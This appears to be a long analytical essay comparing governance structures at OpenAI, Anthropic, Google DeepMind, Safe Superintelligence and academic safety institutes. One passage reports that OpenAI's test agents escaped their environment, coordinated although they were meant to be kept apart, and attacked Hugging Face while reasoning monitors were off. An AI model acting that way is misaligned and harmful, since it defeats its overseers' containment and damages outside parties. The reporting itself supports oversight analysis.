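Deadlines for suing are especially hard to work with when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI created its subsidiary in 2019, began charging for access to its models in 2020, replaced most of its board in 2023 and restructured in 2025. A donor who sued over the subsidiary in 2019 would have had little evidence of harm. If the deadline was counted from 2019, a donor who waited for better evidence would have been too late by 2023.

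That leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California can take disputes over its agreement to a San Francisco court. But public officials may hesitate to punish a large employer that their state wants to keep. OpenAI's first commitment in the California agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions the thousands of jobs the company provides.

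Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had already complained that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct (Bloomberg, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). However, Bracy reported in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed a continuing investigation of OpenAI.

The suit failed, but OpenAI's directors had to testify under oath, and the trial produced some of the best evidence on how the foundation uses its powers.

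### Two boards and a part-time committee

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Those seven were responsible for both protecting the mission and looking after the business. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together.

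Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is planning, while a separate foundation board might hear about a dangerous model only after its release. But the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is of little use if the foundation's own directors would have to dismiss themselves.

The attorneys general required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano to only the foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on AI standards. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the company's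 board.

Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he has said the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment, it said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

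Still, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also lists directors' outside interests. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. These interests don't prove that anyone made a bad decision. But under the California agreement, the company's board decides which of its members count as independent.

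The Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since it began. Weeks after dismantling an earlier safety team, Altman announced in May 2024 that he would lead the committee himself, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). At the time, the committee could only make recommendations. Now the committee can stop a release, and its chair can't sit on the company's board.

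The committee has used that authority. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said it met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this encouraging but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were delayed, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Without those details, we can't tell whether the committee prevented something serious or asked for small changes that the company would have accepted from anyone.

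OpenAI faced its hardest challenge in the summer of 2026, when agents it was testing before any release escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests.

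Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI broke the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The evidence doesn't settle this, because the directors may not have known about any of these choices. If so, the structure failed in a different way, because the directors had the power to stop the tests but no way of finding out that they should. The foundation has hired people to make grants but has no known staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the foundation was "not a research organization" but a grantmaking one, and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

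Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain also checked 20 of the commitments. It judged that OpenAI was complying with five, presumed that it was complying with another eight, and had doubts about five. The last two weren't yet due. Even lawyers who follow OpenAI closely could only presume compliance with the eight, because nobody publishes the minutes, contracts or policies that would show whether it had complied. Similar rules at a new organisation could be just as hard to check if those documents stay private.

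OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It could fairly point out that few companies let a charity's committee stop their products. After the Hugging Face attack, it also slowed some of its training, promised new safeguards and said the committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI may well be ahead of other companies on governance, but the critics are asking whether its directors have enough independence and information for the job.

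### Safety teams inside the company

The committee depends on what OpenAI's researchers discover and tell it. The company has repeatedly reorganised the teams that do this research. In July 2023, it promised one of them, the Superalignment team, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Because the promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, the team's share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's total grew tenfold.

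In May 2024 the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A press report quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* says the team had only a tiny fraction of OpenAI's researchers even at its largest. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The company's managers had made the promise in a public statement, and the team had no contract it could use to enforce it.

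The public then learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, which explained why former staff had said so little. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists revealed them. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

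Staff who stayed could also have trouble publishing. Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. He is one former employee with strong views, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But if researchers need a company's permission to publish, the company can apply this kind of pressure without outsiders seeing it.

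In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

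The merger could help safety researchers. If they work alongside the people who train a model, they can find a problem while it's still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may see the model only when it's nearly finished. But the same executive is now responsible for both safety and research, so the arrangement works only if that person is willing to let safety tests delay their own research projects.

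OpenAI then split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the team as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart. The Next Web dates the decision to August, after the Hugging Face attack, so it probably didn't contribute to the attack. Critics sometimes imply that it did, and the *OpenAI Report Card* says the split happened just before the attack.

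### Three dismissals in October 2026

The clearest dispute over outside scrutiny began when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports appeared by 2 October. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned claims that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

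A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, as a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They say that they followed the working norms of the time and did not leak information to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

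OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). But it didn't specify what the three had shared or which policies they had broken.

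Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies have secrets that employees shouldn't share, even with a trusted evaluator, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves. But OpenAI has an equally obvious interest in how people see the dismissals, and it hasn't published its investigation. Both accounts could be mostly true if the written policy was strict and everyone had been ignoring it.

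An earlier case looks similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking after he had sent the board a memo about poor security. He maintains that the document he shared contained nothing confidential. *OpenAI #8* gives his account but warns that it's only one side of the story.

Whatever the three did, their former colleagues now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. An engineer who doesn't know what counts as sensitive will share less, and the evaluators may never learn what they missed. OpenAI could have reduced this harm by giving staff written rules on what they could share with METR, and by letting the Safety and Security Committee review the case before anyone was dismissed. The three wrote to the committee only after they had lost their jobs.

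### What one case can tell a founder

OpenAI's history shows that a charity's legal control is not enough by itself. In 2023 the board had every formal power it needed and still lost within a week. One case doesn't show how often such control fails, or whether a better-prepared board would have won.

It also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without a charity in charge. An ordinary company could have carried out the December 2024 plan without asking any attorney general. Nonprofit control was too weak to keep the original design, but the charity's legal status gave two states a reason to intervene. They secured a safety committee that can stop a release and a foundation with a stake then worth about $130 billion.

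OpenAI is also an extreme case because it needed billions of dollars and a giant supplier of computing power. A small research organisation could still make some of the same mistakes, such as giving its directors no staff of their own or relying on a single supplier that could end its work. OpenAI's history also doesn't show which effects came from the charity and which came from OpenAI's leaders, who stayed largely the same while the structure changed. Other labs have had different leaders and tried different ways to limit their investors' control.

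## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence: limits on investor control

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, started it in 2021 as a company with ordinary investors. Two years later, they gave a small group of outsiders the right to elect some of its directors. No charity has ever controlled the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its governance rules to buyers, so people outside the company can now work out who would win most disputes about how to run it.

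### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and in most PBCs the shareholders elect the whole board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this was not enough, because a PBC's directors aren't directly accountable to the public whose interests they have to weigh. The founders therefore let people who don't own the company elect some of the directors.

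The trust is a purpose trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns a single Class T share, which earns no profits and has no vote on ordinary matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that opened the share sale, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that they serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. The notice requirement gives the company's managers a chance to argue against a candidate, but not to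 veto one. One-year terms also make it easy for a majority of the trustees to drop a colleague who keeps disagreeing with them.

Four of the five seats had occupants at the time of the sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
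- Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

All four trustees have had distinguished careers, but none made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee has a similar gap, since its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. By comparison, both directors who sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board are AI researchers. Anthropic could reply that most AI safety experts have ties to a lab and that trustees can ask for technical advice, but the trustees would still have to know when to ask.

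The trustees get advance notice of some major decisions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Under the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). If they object to a decision, they can advise against it or replace directors, though the new directors may not vote differently. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) therefore overstates the trust's power when it describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

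The trust also gained its power slowly. Under the 2023 design, it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). It gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026. Its appointees became a majority on 14 April, when it chose Vas Narasimhan of Novartis.

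The trust's directors soon lost their majority. Jay Kreps, one of them, resigned in May, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. In October, loops found that the seat was still empty and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat. A founder who copies this design should set a deadline for filling vacancies and say who fills the seat if the trustees miss it.

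### Five classes of share

Anthropic's seven co-founders each have about 240 million ordinary shares, by Lichtenberg's account, which adds up to roughly a tenth of the company. They would have lost control under ordinary voting, so Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special share for them before its IPO, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic now has five classes of share.

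| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
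| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder resolutions and elects three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote therefore doesn't help them win any of the trust's seats.

The seven founders also have to agree with one another. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. These examples show what would happen in practice:

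| Dispute | Result |
|---|---|
| The public backs a resolution that the founders oppose. | The founders win, with at least 50.1%. |
| The founders can't agree, and Class A holders vote 70–30 in favour. | Class F also splits 70–30, and the resolution passes. |
| The trust's four directors want to cancel a large contract, and the other three don't. | The trust's directors win 4–3. |
| The same dispute arises while one of the trust's seats is empty. | The vote is 3–3. Under the charter before the sale, the chief executive would decide. |

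Public shareholders can therefore win a vote only when the founders are divided. According to the filing, buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

Before the sale, common shareholders elected two directors, and holders of voting preferred shares, the type venture investors usually buy, elected a third. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills all three seats, so outside investors have lost the only seat that was theirs. The trust still has its four seats.

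The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. Public investors would then control the general vote, but they couldn't replace all their directors at once because the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Even if they won every seat open to them, they would hold three of the seven seats. The trust's share has no expiry date.

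### Who can remove the trust

The right to elect directors gives a trust little control if stockholders can abolish that right. Under the 2023 rules, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust or the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. If a few large investors had enough votes between them, they could have removed the trust's powers whenever they agreed to.

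The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override, as loops found. Class T could become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. But the trust agreement and a voting agreement weren't public. loops presumed that the trust agreement still let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, and thought the voting agreement might limit whom the trust could appoint.

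After the sale, the founders and employees can override the trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. This helps to explain why employees now have shares that pay them nothing and carry only a few votes. Under the old rule, outside investors could in principle have combined to override the trust. Now they can't do it alone, but the managers whom the trust is supposed to oversee can if their staff agree.

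Changing the charter in the ordinary way would be much harder for the founders. Under Delaware law, the board normally has to propose the change and a majority of the votes has to approve it. If the change would harm the rights of one class of share, that class usually gets its own vote. The trust could therefore block a change through either its directors or its share. The founders could block it with their 50.1%, and the public couldn't block it unless the founders disagreed with each other. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, is right that changing the structure takes agreement from several groups, but the override matters most in a crisis because it doesn't need the trust's agreement.

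If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If they sided with the founders, they could also overrule the trust by a vote. A formal vote is better than a mass threat to resign, because it has rules and takes time, and the trustees can put their case to the staff. But most of the voters would own shares in the company and work for the person they were voting on.

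### Protection from investors

The design works as intended against hostile investors. A bidder could buy every Class A share at a generous price and still be unable to elect a director as long as the founders agreed with one another. Hart and Zingales' example of amoral drift depends on the bidder gaining control along with the shares, but buying shares on the stock market doesn't give a bidder control of Anthropic.

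Anthropic's investors accepted such terms, although founders often hear that investors won't. The public offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $107 billion before extra shares, according to Zinner, and the buyers could have read beforehand that their votes wouldn't count. Founder control is also common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

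Any link between special shares and better performance may exist only because the most promising companies can demand the most from investors. A small evaluation company has less bargaining power, so it shouldn't expect to get Anthropic's terms. The trust has never cost investors money, and it isn't clear that they would be so relaxed about it if it had.

The protection is weaker against suppliers. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in shares without general voting rights. But both sell Anthropic computing power, and suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment. The chip company Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance it and now owns shares too. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due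 in the first twelve months. Zinner notes that these contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. But they mean a supplier might be able to influence the company without a vote. The cash from the sale should help for a while, because it makes it easier for Anthropic to refuse a lender's demands.

### Protection from the founders

Critics of the design worry more about the people who wrote it than about investors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then chose others. Frazier thinks this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both seem likely to some extent, because founders naturally pick people who share their view of the mission, and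 trustees may need to question that view.

Protecting founders from investors makes a company safer only if investors were the ones pushing it to take risks. Anthropic's own filing gives a reason to question whether they are. By Mowshowitz's account of it, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A founder might sincerely believe that a careful lab must stay at the frontier so that less careful ones don't set the pace, and would then race even without pressure from shareholders.

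The founders can answer that they have less reason than most to chase profit, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge weakens the ordinary financial motive, although someone who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be large. It does not protect against pride, rivalry or sincere mistakes.

The trust was meant to deal with those problems, but it has few visible results so far. Its known actions are mostly appointments, and it was slow to fill the seat that Kreps left. There is no public example of trustees removing a director or forcing a change to a release. The lack of public interventions doesn't show whether the trust is effective. Managers may be changing their plans because they expect trustees to object, or they may be ignoring the trustees.

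A more basic problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether the board has the final say on a release. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that managers must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has written authority to stop such a release. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's money and management than most of OpenAI's directors, but their power to change who sits on the board is a blunt and slow way to stop an imminent release. A new organisation could combine the strengths of both designs by giving financially independent people written authority to stop specific actions.

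Other critics think the trust could become too strong. Fortune (2026) compares such arrangements with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought it. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states sold pension fund investments worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever couldn't easily remove the board members responsible. One critic told Fortune that they "could do whatever they wanted". The objection is fair for any guardian who chooses their own successors. Anthropic's override is one answer to it, but would be a better one if it didn't depend on the founders. An outside body, such as a court or a panel of other charities, could have the power to remove trustees who break the trust's rules but not those who merely make expensive decisions.

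### DeepMind asks Google for independence

DeepMind's founders sought stronger safeguards after selling the company to Google, and failed to get them. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and reportedly agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics board. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google refused, and Hassabis told staff that the talks were over.

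DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. Google owned all of it and paid for its losses, and in 2019 its parent company waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and the right to hire replacements. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. Hassabis took charge of the combined organisation, Google DeepMind, which has since developed Google's main commercial models. The merger gave the founders more influence inside Google but made the research even harder to separate from Google's products.

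Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes in its parent company through special shares. They could have approved a looser arrangement for DeepMind even if every other shareholder objected, so ordinary investors were not really the obstacle. Founder control at the parent company protected the wishes of Google's founders rather than those of DeepMind's. A safety group that joins a larger organisation should get its rights over publication, money and closure in writing before it signs, while it can still go somewhere else.

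Independence might not have made DeepMind safer. The company would still have needed enormous computing power, and might have come to depend on Google as much as OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft. Most of what we know about the talks comes from people who described them to reporters, so Google's reasons are less clear than the result.

### Safe Superintelligence promises patience

Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build only one thing, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing in the meantime. It promised in its announcement that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

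Safe Superintelligence has no customers, and so no launch dates or quarterly sales to protect. Nobody there has to choose between finishing a safety test and meeting a deadline. But it still took money from investors who wanted a return. It raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, from venture capital firms including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised another $2 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. Its investors have agreed to wait while it has no product, but they may eventually want very large profits.

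The announcement didn't mention a trust, a special class of share or any outside directors. The promise depended on the founders staying in charge and continuing to mean it. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and the promise survived only because Sutskever turned down an offer that someone else might have accepted. Gross then left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive.

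Sutskever has since become less firm about the plan itself. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the company might release something earlier, partly because superintelligence could take a long time and partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. These are sensible reasons to change a plan, but outsiders can't tell whether such a change is due to them or to commercial pressure, because no independent person has to approve or explain it. Anthropic's trust has faults, but its trustees at least have some rights that the chief executive can't cancel alone.

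### Comparing the labs

Two published comparisons examine whether any of these structures changes what companies do. The more direct one is Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large technology companies. It compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic on their structures, their conduct and how others could enforce their missions. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they all "move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of financial interests.

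The comparison suggests that a well-designed charter may not be enough, but three companies can't show that structure has no effect. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and all need vast amounts of computing power, so competition could hide a real difference between them. Comparing their public conduct may also miss private decisions. Lévesque's explanation is that building AI is too expensive for companies to ignore investors, which is much less of a problem for a small research organisation.

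For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. None of the eight got above a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. The index did not include Safe Superintelligence.

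The order fits the idea that a special structure helps a little, since the ordinary company came last of the three, but the gap is small and has other possible explanations. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI talked about safety from the start, and the two companies may have published more of the policies the graders looked for. The panel also included governance in the grade, so a company with an unusual structure could score higher even if it behaved no differently.

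A better comparison would record how often a board, trust or committee asked for a delay, how long the delay lasted, what the company lost by waiting and whether the managers agreed. OpenAI's chair of safety has given some of this information under oath, and Anthropic's trustees could publish theirs every year without revealing trade secrets.

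## Universities and government institutes as homes for safety research

Universities and government institutes don't sell AI models, so they lack the most obvious reason a frontier lab has to test its own models leniently. But a university department can stop a safety group from hiring, and ministers can rename a government institute, move it or change its purpose.

### What academic freedom protects

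Academic freedom is the right of scholars to choose their own questions and publish their answers without risking their jobs. In the United States it rests mainly on tenure. After a trial period of about six years, a university either lets a professor go or offers a permanent post, from which it can dismiss the professor only for reasons such as serious misconduct, incompetence or a financial emergency. Britain abolished tenure for new appointments in 1988, but the same law protected academics' freedom to question received wisdom and voice unpopular opinions.

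If a tenured professor reports that a company's model can help people make a nerve agent, the company can complain to the university's president and cancel a donation, but the president can't easily punish the professor. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had no comparable protection.

Tenure protects a professor's job, but an AI company can still refuse to let the professor use its next model. Most of the people who do the research also don't have tenure. About two thirds of American faculty neither have it nor are on track for it. PhD students depend on their supervisors, and junior researchers and engineers often have contracts that end when a grant does. In a group of ten, the professor may be the only person who can offend a sponsor without risking their job, and may decide not to because the other nine need the sponsor's money.

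Universities also expect their researchers to publish. A company that sponsors a project can usually read the paper first and delay it for a month or two while it applies for a patent, but most universities refuse to give sponsors a veto. American universities also have a legal reason to refuse. Export controls exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, and a university can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor block publication. Without the exemption, the university might need a government licence before some of its foreign students could join the work.

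This openness is a drawback when the results are dangerous. University ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under American rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A group that finds a reliable way to break a model's safeguards may therefore have to decide alone whether to publish the method.

Peer review adds a check by other scientists, but reviewers rarely rerun the experiments. They also tend to favour questions they already think are important, which may not include extinction or loss of control.

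### What a university costs

Universities hire slowly, because a committee has to advertise a post, interview candidates and often satisfy people from other departments. They also pay much less than frontier labs. Some scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom, as Aghion and colleagues assume in their model, but the engineers who keep large experiments running may value that freedom less.

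Computing power is harder to replace. Few university groups can afford to train anything like a frontier model, but they can study open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is small enough for a lot of useful research. But a university group can't use an open model to check the safeguards on a closed one, or to examine a model that a lab hasn't released.

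A professor who needs more computing time can ask a lab for a grant or free access. The professor will want to apply again next year, and so has a reason to avoid criticising the lab even if nobody there makes a threat. The university will defend the professor's right to publish a critical paper, but it won't replace the computing time if the lab stops providing it.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

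The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from the technology author James Martin. It was initially set up for three years. Most of what follows comes from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who worked there, warns that his account isn't unbiased.

Money was short at first, and the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt they had to write papers that ordinary academics would recognise. Job candidates felt the same pressure because outside faculty members sat on the hiring panels. In less than two years the institute produced 40 journal papers and five books, but it did some of this work to satisfy a grant.

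The institute was still free to change direction. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Hardly anyone was funding AI safety research in 2009, so a group that followed its funders' priorities would probably not have expanded the chapter into a book.

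In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of the faculty, from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. The institute no longer lacked donors, as the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had promised it up to £13.4 million in 2018.

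A hiring freeze can eventually close an institute even if nobody objects to its research. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, an institute of 40 people has about 20 left after three years. Academic freedom protects what researchers write, but it doesn't give them the right to recruit colleagues or accept donations.

Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's bureaucracy. An explanation posted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down* is that the institute didn't fit the surrounding administrative culture. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the final report also suggests that the institute should perhaps have put more work into university politics. The faculty's side is much less well documented. It may have had good reasons, since philosophers would have struggled to supervise research on AI and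 pandemics. Bostrom's apology in January 2023 for a racist email from the 1990s can't have helped, but the freeze had already lasted three years by then.

### One group leaves and another lasts

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford during the freeze and became a nonprofit, which it said gave it more flexibility. It still shared a building with the Future of Humanity Institute, but it could advertise for a chief of staff and research fellows while the institute could not hire anyone. GovAI also planned a conference and student prizes, and considered making grants.

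After leaving Oxford, GovAI no longer depended on a faculty, but it relied on a handful of charitable funders, including Open Philanthropy, and on a temporary fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its president, Allan Dafoe, ran a strategy and governance team at DeepMind. Two of its five advisers, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were on OpenAI's board at the time. Staying at Oxford wouldn't have prevented these company ties, because academics also take jobs and board seats at AI companies. But staff at a small nonprofit have fewer colleagues from outside the field who might find such ties strange.

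The Center for Human-Compatible AI has survived as part of the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also a major donor to the Oxford institute, which shared the center's concern about advanced AI. Most academics at the time thought that concern eccentric.

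Berkeley's centre grew out of a department that already taught AI. Russell had a permanent post there long before the centre existed. Many of the centre's researchers are PhD students admitted in the normal way, and they publish at the normal AI conferences. The department's professors know how to judge this work. The Oxford institute relied much more on researchers with temporary contracts, working on subjects that its faculty didn't teach.

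Fitting into a department limits what a centre can research, because a student at Berkeley needs a thesis that computer scientists will accept. The Berkeley centre also depends on a few professors, whom companies can hire. Anca Dragan, one of its leading researchers, left to run AI safety at Google DeepMind in 2024. With only one surviving centre and one closed one to compare, the personalities involved may explain the outcomes as much as the departments do. A founder who wants a university home should still look for a department that would value the work even without the grant, and get written rights to hire, raise money and leave.

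### Britain's institute inside government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence. It has a chair and a vice-chair, but no board that can overrule a minister.

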